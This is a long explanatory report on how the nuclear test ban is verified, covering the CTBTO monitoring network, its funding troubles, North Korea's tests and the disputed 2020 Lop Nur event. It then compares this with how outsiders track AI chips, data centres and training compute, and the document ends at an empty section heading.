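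Radionuclide stations supply the proof that an explosion was nuclear. They draw air through filters and detect the gamma rays of fission products such as barium-140. The treaty also provides for 40 of them to measure xenon, an inert gas that can seep out after an underground explosion even when the rock traps everything else. CTBTO had certified 26 of these gas systems by the end of 2025. Radionuclide evidence is slow to arrive and gives little indication of exactly where the explosion took place. The air also always contains varying amounts of radioactive xenon, so CTBTO has been running mobile detectors in Japan to measure normal levels. The planners of 1947 similarly wanted to measure the air before looking for bomb debris. The 16 laboratories re-examine samples from the stations.

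The IMS has no satellites. Looking for the double flash of an atmospheric explosion therefore remains a task for national technical means.

### From the station to the member states

Equipment at each primary seismic station attaches a code to the data so that the recipient can check that they are authentic. In 1958, Western delegates had worried that a government could reverse a seismometer's wires at its own observatory. Authentication does not rule that out, because it protects the data only after the sensor has produced them, but annual calibration and readings from stations in other countries make such tampering harder.

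The data travel to Vienna by satellite, mobile network or cable. Computers there pick out signals at individual stations, work out which ones belong to the same event, and produce an automatic list of events with a first estimate of time, place and size. In 2025 a working group of the member states approved a new program, NET-VISA, as the starting point for this analysis. It estimates which set of events would best explain the whole record, taking account of stations that should have detected an event but did not, rather than only grouping arrival times that fit together.

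Analysts then correct the automatic list and add events that the computers missed to produce the Reviewed Event Bulletin. Oleson reports that they reviewed about 100 to 300 events on a normal day and sometimes more than 1,000. The centre also screens out events that are probably natural. For example, it would screen out the mountain event if that turned out to be 50 kilometres deep.

If the tremor was shallow, it remains a possible explosion, and the staff watch for radioactive material over the following days or weeks. When a station downwind detects some, they use weather data to calculate where the air came from and whether its path fits the time and place of the tremor. States will also be able to request an expert technical analysis. The centre is writing software for this that compares a new event's waveforms with those of older events.

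"We don't decide whether an event is nuclear or non-nuclear in nature," the centre's director at the time, Randy Bell, told Oleson. Only the member states judge whether anyone has broken the treaty.

This division of labour protects the organisation's reputation for neutrality, since its staff never have to accuse a member. But it leaves more work to governments that may be unable to do it. By mid-2025 about 2,000 people in 153 states had access to the data, while 34 signatories had no access. The CTBTO gives states free software and training so that they can check an event. Shared data cannot stop states from disagreeing, but it removes one source of the trouble in 1959, when the Soviet and American delegations could not agree on which readings to count.

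The United States has its own, more sensitive system. Terry Wallace, a seismologist at Los Alamos, told Oleson that the United States and other developed countries will always look to their own capabilities first, and that covering the whole world means placing stations farther apart. Bell said the United States still benefits because international data carry more weight in diplomacy. It also received data from all the stations, although only about a tenth were on American territory.

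### A treaty not in force

The CTBT will become binding 180 days after 44 named states have all ratified it, so any one of them can block it. These are the states that took part in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament and had nuclear power or research reactors. In February 2026, nine ratifications were missing (Floyd, 2026, *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*). China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed.

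The treaty has much wider support overall, with 187 signatures and, as of February, 178 ratifications. Tonga has since ratified it, according to the *EU Statement on the occasion of the sixty-seventh session* (2026), but is not one of the 44. The Trump administration does not intend to seek American ratification, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats*.

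The network can run before the treaty enters into force because of how the signatories worded the Commission's task. The treaty requires its verification system to be ready when it enters into force, and the Commission's job is to prepare for that. A network of more than 300 facilities cannot be ready on the first day unless somebody has already built it and run it for years, so "preparation" includes provisional operation. Planners expected this phase to last three years, but it has lasted nearly thirty.

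States that refuse to ratify the treaty still take part in the network. China hosts stations, and the CTBTO certified another Chinese infrasound station in 2025. The United States has been one of the network's most generous donors of equipment and money beyond its dues.

Because of the provisional status, the CTBTO has to rely on separate agreements with host countries for tasks such as importing spare parts without tax or customs delays. By the end of 2025, 50 of the 89 hosts had signed one, and 42 of these agreements were in force.

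The greatest loss while the CTBT is not in force is on-site inspection, which *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026) lists among the verification measures that must wait for entry into force. An inspection team would search the area of a suspicious event for evidence of a nuclear explosion and of who was responsible. In 1963 negotiators could not agree on how many inspections to allow. The CTBT provides for them, but nobody can request one yet. CTBTO keeps a list of about 240 people trained to stand in for inspectors and runs exercises with them. It held large exercises in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014, and a third is scheduled for October and November 2026, according to Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026* (2025).

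### Missing stations, unpaid dues and ageing equipment

Of the 337 planned facilities, 307 had been certified by February 2026. The other 30 are two laboratories and 28 stations. Eight of those stations have their equipment and lack only certification. At the end of 2025, two more were under construction, five were in contract negotiations, and work had not started on the remaining 13. The number of certified facilities is rising slowly, by about one station in 2025.

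Certification shows that a station met the technical requirements when CTBTO checked it, but not that it is working today. The 45 certified primary stations, out of 50 planned, had data availability of 87.8 per cent, so on average they supplied as much data as about 40 stations working full time. In 2025 CTBTO made 18 urgent purchases for stations that had failed or were about to fail.

The Commission's 2025 budget was $81.5 million plus €57.8 million. CTBTO reports this as $139.3 million by counting one euro as one dollar, but at the July 2025 exchange rate it was about $149 million. The Commission's budgets since 1997 have totalled about $3.15 billion, with about 80 per cent going to verification.

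In November 2025 the member states froze the budget for 2026 and 2027 in nominal terms. If prices rise by 3 per cent a year, the 2027 budget will buy about 6 per cent less than the 2025 one did. The G77 (2026), which speaks for many developing countries, complained of the burden on their finances but also wanted the budget to keep pace with inflation where feasible.

By the end of 2025 CTBTO had collected about 84 per cent of that year's dues, down from about 94 or 95 per cent a year earlier, leaving a shortfall of roughly $13 million and €10 million. CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026) lists the United States among 20 states that had paid only part of their 2025 dues. By 23 August 2026, 95 states had paid that year's dues in full and 27, including China and Russia, had paid in part. The United States appears on neither of CTBTO's lists for that date, so it had paid nothing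 towards 2026. The year was not over, and many smaller countries had not paid either, but the American share is the largest. In 2007 it was nearly a quarter of the budget, according to The Washington Times (2007). That year the United States lost its vote in the organisation over $38 million of arrears.

Meanwhile, much of the equipment is wearing out at once, because CTBTO installed so many stations in the same few years. Perez Campos and Grobbelaar (2025), in *The development of a long term strategy for the sustainment*, estimate that 36 per cent of stations are due to have major parts replaced. They find a "critical funding gap" and warn that stations of similar age could fail at the same time. That would be worse than the same number of scattered failures, because it could leave a whole region uncovered.

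CTBTO worked on 62 replacement projects in 2025. It has also kept sturdy equipment running beyond its planned life, which saves money now but makes later breakdowns more likely. States softened the freeze by giving up $12.4 million of an earlier cash surplus that would otherwise have gone back to them, and $9.9 million of this one-off sum went to upkeep, which is a recurring cost. In May 2026 the European Union asked the secretariat for contingency plans in case dues remained unpaid (*EU Statement on the occasion of the sixty-ninth session*, 2026).

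Auxiliary seismic stations are also vulnerable because their host countries must pay for maintenance, while CTBTO's regular budget covers only authenticating and transmitting the data. Stations in wealthy countries often belong to a national earthquake network that maintains them, but some developing countries struggle to maintain theirs. Donors such as the European Union, Germany and Italy have helped, and two broken stations in Indonesia resumed operation in 2025.

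### Tsunami warnings and other civil uses

The International Monitoring System was built to detect nuclear tests, which are now very rare. In January 2026, the CTBTO marked the longest period without a nuclear test since 1945. The system's instruments still record events every day, mostly earthquakes, and states have found other uses for the data.

Member states were slow to allow other uses of IMS data, and some had wanted it used only for test monitoring. In December 2004, a tsunami in the Indian Ocean killed more than 200,000 people. IMS sensors had recorded the event, and member states soon agreed to share data with tsunami warning centres. By the end of 2025, 22 countries had signed agreements to receive the data, and about 120 stations were supplying it. The centres report that the data helps them recognise dangerous earthquakes and issue warnings sooner. Scientists have also used IMS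 records to study whales, volcanoes and the climate, under 225 free-access contracts between 2011 and mid-2025.

Civil use improves the monitoring. Bell told Oleson that what he regarded as noise could be another researcher's signal, and that a better method of extracting it would also help his own analysts find smaller events. Natural disasters also test the equipment, and the earthquake off Japan in March 2011 and its aftermath tested it more thoroughly than any exercise an operator could have arranged. Seismic and hydroacoustic stations recorded the earthquake, infrasound stations picked up an explosion at the Fukushima nuclear plant, and radionuclide stations tracked the fallout around the world.

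Civil uses also give governments that are not especially worried about nuclear tests a reason to support the network. At a 2025 conference on the treaty, Germany called the IMS a "smoke detector" and mentioned its value for earthquake and tsunami warnings, according to Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs*. Vela's successors gained similar protection by sharing satellites with GPS.

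The protection is weaker for the IMS, because tsunami warnings can reach countries that have paid nothing towards the network. *Sustainment of the International Monitoring System* (Pérez Campos, 2025) lists the United States among the countries with tsunami agreements, but the United States still fell behind with its dues. The benefits are also uneven across the four technologies. Tsunami centres use seismic and hydroacoustic data, but radionuclide stations, whose data can prove that an explosion was nuclear, have far fewer everyday users to complain when one breaks down.

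## The International Monitoring System's record: North Korea and the disputed event of 2020

North Korea has announced six nuclear tests, the first in 2006 and the last in 2017, and the IMS detected all of them. In February 2026 the United States accused China of a much smaller secret test on 22 June 2020. The IMS had recorded two weak seismic events at the time of the alleged test, but the CTBTO could not establish their cause. The CTBT bans all nuclear explosions, but the IMS can identify only those above a certain size, and the alleged Chinese test would have been below it.

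### Six tests in North Korea

All six tests took place at Punggye-ri, under a mountain in the north-east of the country. Nobody has calibrated the site with an explosion of known size, so the table gives a range for each yield. The lower figure applies if the rock carries seismic waves as well as it does in eastern Kazakhstan (A = 4.45 in the magnitude formula), and the higher figure applies if it carries them as poorly as in Nevada (A = 4.05). The magnitudes come from the CTBTO.

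| Date | Magnitude | Calculated yield | Radioactive xenon at IMS stations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.1 | 0.3–1.2 kt | Yes, after about two weeks |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.5 | 1.2–4 kt | None |
| 12 February 2013 | 4.9 | 4–14 kt | Yes, after 55 days |
| 6 January 2016 | 4.8 | 3–10 kt | None conclusive |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.1 | 7–25 kt | None conclusive |
| 3 September 2017 | 6.1 | 160–540 kt | None conclusive |

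Magnitude estimates also differ. The US Geological Survey put the last test at 6.3, according to *North Korea's Underground Nuclear Tests Are Reactivating Dormant Earthquake Fault Lines* (Phelan, 2026). That difference of 0.2 almost doubles the calculated yield.

Twenty-two of the network's seismic stations registered North Korea's 2006 test. The number rose to 61 in 2009 and 94 in 2013, and more than 100 stations recorded the 2017 test. The tests were getting larger, and the CTBTO was also adding stations.

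The seismic data alone showed where and when each event happened and that it was a shallow explosion rather than an earthquake, but could not show that it was nuclear. In principle, a government could produce a similar signal by filling a tunnel with chemical explosives. Matching the 2006 test would have taken several hundred tonnes or more. Matching the 2017 test would have taken well over 100,000 tonnes, so the size of that signal was itself strong evidence of a nuclear explosion. North Korea also announced the tests, which settled who was responsible.

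Xenon supplied the direct evidence in two cases. In 2006 a station at Yellowknife in northern Canada, more than 7,000 kilometres away, detected xenon-133 about two weeks after the test. In 2013 no xenon was detected until 55 days after the test, when a station at Takasaki in Japan picked up two forms of the gas, xenon-133 and xenon-131m, whose half-lives are about 5 and 12 days. Over 55 days the first decays to less than a thousandth of its original amount and the second to about 4 per cent, so the ratio between them indicates the age of the gas. Tracerlab had used the ratio of molybdenum to barium in a similar way in 1949. The xenon ratio at Takasaki was consistent with an explosion on the day of the test.

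A test can easily leave no such trace. The heat and pressure of a deep explosion can seal the surrounding rock, and gas that seeps out weeks later has largely decayed. The wind may carry what is left away from any station or dilute it below what the instruments can measure. Factories that make medical isotopes also release xenon-133, so a faint reading may not come from a test. The 2017 test was by far the largest of the six explosions, and South Korea reported traces of xenon after it, but the IMS stations produced nothing conclusive.

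The tests have also made the area harder to monitor. Phelan reports that scientists have recorded 1,399 local earthquakes since testing began, far more than in earlier records. Analysts would have to distinguish any small future test at Punggye-ri from these earthquakes.

### The American allegation

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out nuclear explosive tests and had prepared for others with yields in the hundreds of tons (DiNanno 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). He named one date, 22 June 2020, and said China had hidden its testing by decoupling (muffling the blast in a large cavity).

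The State Department had been moving towards this position for years. In 2019 it said that China had "probably" carried out several weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018, but it did not conclude that China had violated the treaty. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) calls DiNanno's statement the first direct American accusation of a violation. The statement came about three months after President Trump ordered nuclear testing to resume "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno used the alleged tests to explain that phrase.

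Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave the evidence on 17 February. An IMS station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75 about 720 kilometres away at Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. He saw very little possibility that it was anything but "a singular explosion", according to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026). Six days later in Geneva he called it a "probable explosion", as the Star Tribune reported. He based this on comparisons with past explosions and earthquakes, and said that the signal did not resemble a mining blast. (Mining companies usually set off many charges a fraction of a second apart, which spreads out the signal.)

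The past explosions used for comparison were much larger than the event of 2020. The ten Chinese tests between 1990 and 1996 had magnitudes between 4.9 and 6.5, according to the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026). Even the weakest moved the ground about 140 times as much as the 2020 event. With a signal so much smaller, noise may hide the features that distinguish a large explosion from an earthquake.

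The State Department may have other evidence. Electronic eavesdropping, photographs of equipment or air samples could all expose a small test, but US officials have not said whether they have any of these for 2020, according to Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026). In *Nuclear Testing*, Mukhatzhanova and Alvira (2026) report that Yeaw acknowledged some countries might not trust American assessments and that he expected more information to follow.

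### What the IMS recorded

On the day of DiNanno's speech in February, Robert Floyd, CTBTO's executive secretary, said that the IMS had not detected any event on 22 June 2020 consistent with a nuclear test explosion. In a second statement on 17 February, Floyd (2026) said that the network had detected two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart at 9:18 UTC, the time the Americans had given. They were far too small for CTBTO to assess their cause with confidence.

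Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds it unclear why the first statement did not mention the two events. One likely explanation is that the first statement was about tests in the hundreds of tonnes, while the second was about whatever had happened at a particular minute. The network had detected something it could not identify, but the first statement left the impression that the stations had recorded nothing of interest.

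Floyd had made a stronger claim on 30 October 2025, when he said that the IMS "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet". That claim is hard to reconcile with his 2026 statements unless "nuclear weapon test explosion" means only a fairly large one.

CTBTO's positions for the two events are about 59 kilometres apart, and Osugi puts them more than 100 kilometres from the test site. Both distances are too uncertain to prove much, because NORSAR, the Norwegian seismology foundation, found that only the station in Kazakhstan had detected the events. A single array can estimate a wave's direction from the order in which it reaches the sensors, and the distance to the source from the delay between the faster and slower waves. At 720 kilometres, a five-degree error in direction shifts the location by about 60 kilometres.

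### Independent analyses

NORSAR reported on 19 February that it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. According to Liang, it found strong compression waves relative to shear waves, a pattern that explosions tend to produce. But a natural earthquake can look the same from one station, because it sends out more compression waves in some directions than in others. With several stations around the event, seismologists could have checked whether the pattern was the same on every side.

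NORSAR estimated the yield at 3 to 15 tonnes. The magnitude formulas give similar yields for magnitude 2.75, about 5 tonnes in rock like Kazakhstan's and about 18 tonnes in rock like Nevada's, although seismologists derived the formulas from far larger explosions. Christopher Wright, who co-wrote the study of the 1979 Vela flash, told Science that a chemical explosion of a few tons could have caused the signal. He thought nothing the Americans had released showed that the event was an explosion, that it was nuclear, or even that it came from the test site.

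*China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the German research institute SWP, takes the allegation more seriously. It attributes an estimate of 10 tons to the State Department and multiplies this by 20 to 40 to allow for decoupling (muffling the explosion), which gives a true yield of 200 to 400 tons. It then argues that such a yield strongly suggests a nuclear explosion, because the chemical explosions in permitted weapons experiments are smaller. This reasoning is close to circular, because the yield is that large only if China muffled the explosion, and the main reason to think it did is the allegation itself.

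SWP also cites the 12-second gap, since a cavity may collapse shortly after an explosion and produce a second signal. But according to Science, two small earthquakes can also occur close together. The seismologist Steven Gibbons, whose comments the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money reproduced, noticed that the recording released by the Americans contains a signal about 10 seconds before the one they had aligned with the first waves of the comparison earthquakes. Both signals came from a similar direction. If these are CTBTO's two events and the second was a collapse, the Americans would have aligned the collapse with the earthquakes instead of the explosion that preceded it.

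Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, searched the IMS data for events that the normal analysis had missed. He used the recorded waveform of a known event as a template and looked for similar shapes in the noise. This method can lower the detection threshold by about one unit of magnitude, but only near places where a suitable event has already occurred. He found that the CTBTO's published catalogue for this part of China is complete only down to about magnitude 4.

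Kitov used 76 templates to search for events in a wide area around Lop Nur from 21 to 23 June. CTBTO's analysts had listed only one there in those three days, a magnitude 3.87 event that he judged too strong to be the alleged test. His automatic search found 30, most of them between 6:00 and 15:00 UTC, which suggested mining and other industry. He identified none as a nuclear test, and analysts have yet to review the results. If the list is roughly right, the region has about ten small events a day, so finding one at 9:18 is weak evidence of a test.

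Other kinds of evidence added little. Osugi notes that nobody has announced a detection of radioactive material. This is only a weak point in China's favour, because tests don't reliably release such material. The IMS found no conclusive xenon from four of the six North Korean tests, though those tests were much larger than the alleged 2020 one. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, compared satellite photographs of the site's northern tunnels from 26 March and 25 June 2020. They saw no significant changes, but the site is large and a test in a tunnel might show nothing on the surface.

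Larger events are easier to settle. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake*, studied a magnitude 4.8 event close to the test site and found that its waves looked more like those of local earthquakes than those of past nuclear tests. The network is also useful when nobody is testing, because its data can be used to dismiss false rumours. In late 2024 social media users claimed that two seismic events in northern Iran were secret nuclear tests. Floyd told reporters, including one from the Kurdish outlet Rudaw, that CTBTO's analysis showed both were consistent with earthquakes.

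### China's reply and later developments

China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. China's ambassador said in Geneva that China had never violated the CTBT and urged the United States to reaffirm its moratorium (Shen, 2026, *Remarks by H.E. Amb. SHEN Jian at the High-Level Segment*). Mukhatzhanova and Alvira note that China did not comment on the seismic events themselves.

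China probably has the best data. Its earthquake administration runs a large network of seismometers that foreign scientists mostly cannot use, and the seismologist Paul Richards suggested to Science that China could direct his colleagues to the relevant records. Yeaw complained that China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows near its Nevada site. The United States has also withheld any other evidence it has, so outsiders have had to base their arguments on one faint signal.

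The allegation grew in March, when The Washington Post, as cited by UNITED24 Media, reported that US intelligence agencies believed China had conducted a series of very small tests in recent years. On 29 April Yeaw repeated the charge in his *Statement by the United States to the NPT Review Conference* (2026), but added that Washington had sent Russia and China detailed proposals, some on nuclear testing, and that both had shown some willingness to discuss them. In July China Daily's *Holding the line* (2026) marked 30 years of China's testing moratorium, presenting it as an example of restraint and reliability. By September the US and China were holding quiet talks about China's arsenal amid American doubts about Chinese compliance, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026).

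On 30 September the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives underground to improve its detection of low-yield nuclear tests (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the explosion took place in a tunnel and imitated a decoupled nuclear test. This calibration could show what signal the kind of event alleged by the United States would produce, although an experiment in Nevada cannot reproduce the rock between Lop Nur and Makanchi.

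### A threshold above zero

The designers of the IMS wanted it to detect and identify underground tests of 1 kt or more. It does better than that, and CTBTO now puts the threshold at about 500 tonnes, roughly 3 per cent of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. On 29 April Floyd said that his organisation was "way less confident" below this level, down to "zero plus". In his first February statement he described 500 tonnes as the yield the network can detect, and in his second as the yield it can identify. The second description is better, since the network did detect the two events of 2020.

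The CTBTO could lower the threshold with more stations and better analysis, but it would then have more events to explain. The next table gives estimates of how many, based on the formula for Kazakhstan and the worldwide rate of 21 events a day above magnitude 4. Because these are extrapolations, only the rough proportions matter.

| Explosion | Magnitude | Seismic events at least as large, per day |
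|---|---|---|
| 500 tonnes | 4.2 | about 13 |
| 10 tonnes | 2.95 | about 240 |
| 10 tonnes, muffled by a factor of 40 | 1.75 | about 3,700 |

Even the most sensitive seismometers could not detect every violation, because the treaty's limit does not correspond to any size of signal. Under the American reading, a test violates the treaty if it produces a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. Experiments that stop just short of one are legal. SWP counts 34 of these in the United States since 1992 and puts the fission energy they release at about a ten-thousandth of a gram of TNT. A test that went slightly past the limit might release so little nuclear energy that a seismometer would register only the conventional explosive that set it off, and could not distinguish the test from a legal experiment in the same tunnel.

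Experts also disagree about whether governments agree on where the limit lies. Liang writes that all the negotiating parties understood the ban to cover any self-sustaining chain reaction. Rodgers and Bermudez say, in effect, that the treaty contains no agreed definition and that governments' differences over the limit are partly political. They suggest that if the United States insists on testing, the nuclear powers could permit very small tests, perhaps below 500 tons, and monitor them openly.

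Banning only tests above a minimum yield would bring the rule closer to what the network can check, as the proposed limit of magnitude 4.75 did in 1960. It would also legalise some of the tests the treaty exists to prevent. SWP says that the negotiators left out a minimum yield to avoid loopholes. With a threshold, governments would argue about tests near the limit, and decoupling could make an explosion above it look smaller.

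### How much small tests matter

Critics of the treaty argue that it restrains countries that obey it while others test below the threshold. When the US Senate rejected the CTBT by 51 votes to 48 in 1999, one objection was that nobody could fully verify Chinese and Russian compliance. SWP argues that China has a strong incentive to test because it has carried out only 45 nuclear tests, with poor instruments, compared with 1,054 by the United States. New data could help China check its computer models and design smaller warheads.

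Defenders reply that such small tests have limited military value. The National Research Council's 2012 study, as Liang summarises it, found that tests under 100 tons could help with safety and with simple low-yield weapons. With tests between 100 tons and 1 kt, a country could also develop better implosion designs, which compress the nuclear material with conventional explosives. The defenders' argument is therefore much stronger for a 10-ton explosion than for a 400-ton one. Which figure applies to the 2020 event depends on whether there was any decoupling.

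Decoupling also carries risks for the country that tries it. According to the 2012 study, the reduction is a factor of 20 to 40 in hard rock, compared with a record of 70 in salt, and uncertainty about the actual figure is a serious difficulty for the tester. Rodgers and Bermudez think Lop Nur is suitable because it lies in a salt lake, but Liang says that China's past tests there were in granite and other rock. Kitov adds that gas can escape through cracks in hard rock and expose a test that the seismometers missed. The yield may also be larger than expected, as it was in 1957, when an American safety test called Coulomb-C released the equivalent of 500 tons of TNT, which would be right at the network's threshold today.

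The defenders also argue that the IMS does not work alone. National technical means can concentrate on a few suspicious places. Liang cites a 2020 study which found that recordings of past explosions at known test sites might allow the IMS itself to detect new underground explosions there of a few tons or less. But the dispute over 2020 shows that detecting an event may not settle what it was. A government with satellites and spies may be able to establish that, but it may have to keep much of its evidence secret.

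In his *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd* to the Conference on Disarmament, Floyd (2026) said that the negotiators had foreseen the problem and never meant the IMS to be used alone. Besides on-site inspections, the treaty provides for consultations between governments and for confidence-building measures, under which states can give notice of chemical explosions above 300 tonnes. Inspectors could look for a hidden cavity by measuring small changes in gravity or in how well the ground conducts electricity, according to Science. If inspections had been possible in the summer of 2020, they might have found an explosion site or made an explosion seem much less likely.

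None of these measures is available until the treaty enters into force, so the defenders are partly relying on inspections that nobody can request yet. The American government complains of a gap that US ratification would help to close, but in 2025 the United States was the only country to vote against a UN committee's resolution supporting the treaty. Governments could act sooner by inviting each other to their test sites. The Biden administration invited observers from the other four recognised nuclear powers to the Nevada site, but China and Russia declined.

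## Tracking AI chips, power use and data centres

Training a frontier AI model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and the largest sites that house them use as much electricity as a city. This equipment is the closest thing AI has to the physical signature of a nuclear test. Outsiders can find much of it in satellite photographs and public records, often before it starts operating. It is much harder for them to establish what the chips are doing. The amount of computing needed for any given capability also falls every year.

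### How to recognise an AI data centre

Trackers measure computing capacity against Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. A faster chip counts as several H100-equivalents. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI trends, gives an example in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* that allows 1,500 watts for each H100 and its share of the surrounding computer equipment. At that rate, 100,000 H100s would need about 150 megawatts (MW), or between 180 and 210 MW with cooling and other overheads.

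Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, and the equipment that removes it usually has to stand outside the building or on its roof. Epoch AI looks for cooling units with large fans, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation, a combination that warehouses and factories rarely have. After reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's researchers searched satellite images of the county and found freshly cleared land with buildings that matched an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

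Public records provide details that photographs cannot show. Data centre operators in the United States normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may include the generators' capacity, the owner's name and blueprints. Grid operators report large new demands for power, and companies sometimes announce the number of chips.

Where nobody has published the power capacity, Epoch estimates it from the cooling equipment:

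IT power = (cooling capacity per unit × number of units) / cooling overhead

IT power is what the computers use, and the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow through the towers given in a permit converts to about 212 MW.

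Few estimates are that close. Epoch expects about 80 per cent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It fitted its model to sites with reference figures, so errors may be larger for unfamiliar designs. For a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the researchers first misidentified the type of cooling and estimated 1.5 gigawatts (GW), which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

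Power is also an imperfect guide to computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, as having the most IT power, with 1,037 MW and the equivalent of 818,000 H100s. It lists SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis at 946 MW, but with the equivalent of 1,112,000 H100s. Colossus 2 therefore has about one and a half times as much computing capacity per megawatt, much as the same seismic magnitude corresponded to different explosive yields in Kazakhstan and Nevada. Epoch often has to infer the type of chip from what the owner has been buying.

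### What the public trackers cover

Epoch's public database began with 13 American sites and now covers 96 sites with 15.1 GW of IT power. Epoch estimates that on 3 December 2026 these sites held 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. In September the database covered 86 sites, with an estimated 44 per cent of capacity. The share rose only slightly, probably in part because so much capacity was being built at other sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes another satellite-based tracker, from the firm SemiAnalysis, which sells its data to companies.

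Epoch estimates its coverage against a world total, which it calculates from chip sales. For Nvidia, it divides the company's reported revenue by estimated prices. Nvidia's chief executive provided a rough check on this method by disclosing that the company had shipped 3 million Blackwell-generation chips outside China by October 2025. Epoch's model had given 2.54 million, about 15 per cent too few. Most of the 90 per cent intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two, and the estimates include some chips that are not yet running.

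Sales data also don't show where chips go when they change hands illegally. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025, despite American export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI computing capacity.

Epoch's database is weakest on sites below 100 MW, which are less likely to make the news. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips without any obvious cooling fans outside. A more basic limitation is that Epoch finds many of its sites through announcements, press reports and permits, so its coverage measures how well it finds data centres whose owners have made little effort to hide them. Nobody has tested how well it would find one that a government wanted to keep secret.

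Data centres are easier to spot in advance than nuclear tests. The largest take somewhat under two years to build, and free satellite images show the land being cleared at the start, so Epoch can list many sites long before they open. It needs this warning because the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

### From chips to training compute

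Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. (An H100 can do about this many in a common 16-bit number format, and about twice as many in the less precise 8-bit format that Epoch uses for its comparisons.) Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose they achieve 40 per cent of their maximum. Ninety days is 7.8 million seconds, and the training compute is

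100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP

This is a large training run, but it would occupy only a small part of the largest sites. At the same utilisation and in the 8-bit format, all of Colossus 2 could complete the run in about four days. A site with 100 MW of IT power and the same mix of chips would need about 39 days. Public trackers could miss a site that size.

Developers also keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute, through better algorithms and better training data. How fast this happens is very uncertain:

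- *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a threefold gain a year, though it measured the cost of running models and not of training them.
- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of sixfold for training, but its different methods gave anything from no gain to fiftyfold.
- Anson Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, is tenfold, with an 80 per cent interval of twofold to fiftyfold.
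- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looks at the cheapest model to reach each level of capability and arrives at sixtyfold.

The table applies a range of these rates to the example. At threefold a year, the same capability needs a ninth of the compute after two years, and at Ho's rate of tenfold a year it needs a hundredth.

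| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed after two years | Original chips needed for a 90-day run | Time until the run falls below 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 7.8 × 10^25 | 25,000 | 5.0 years |
| 3× | 3.5 × 10^25 | 11,000 | 3.1 years |
| 6× | 8.6 × 10^24 | 2,800 | 1.9 years |
| 10× | 3.1 × 10^24 | 1,000 | 1.5 years |
| 50× | 1.2 × 10^23 | 40 | 0.9 years |

A thousand H100s need about 1.5 MW. If Ho is right, a capability that required a conspicuous industrial site in one year would fit two years later in a building too ordinary to attract a satellite analyst's attention.

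Any one row may be unreliable because most companies do not publish their training compute, benchmarks become too easy before they can show a long trend, and some models score better on benchmarks than in real work. An earlier paper of Ho's assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. One critic calculated that, without this assumption, progress could be up to nine times slower than the paper had found.

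Ho also discusses evidence that some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In one experiment, the gain from switching to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If this holds for recent improvements, a small hidden cluster would benefit less than the table implies. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, would instead help a small cluster. An early example kept 97 per cent of the larger model's performance with 3 per cent of its training compute. Someone still has to train the large model first, but it can be a different developer.

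### Why fixed thresholds go out of date

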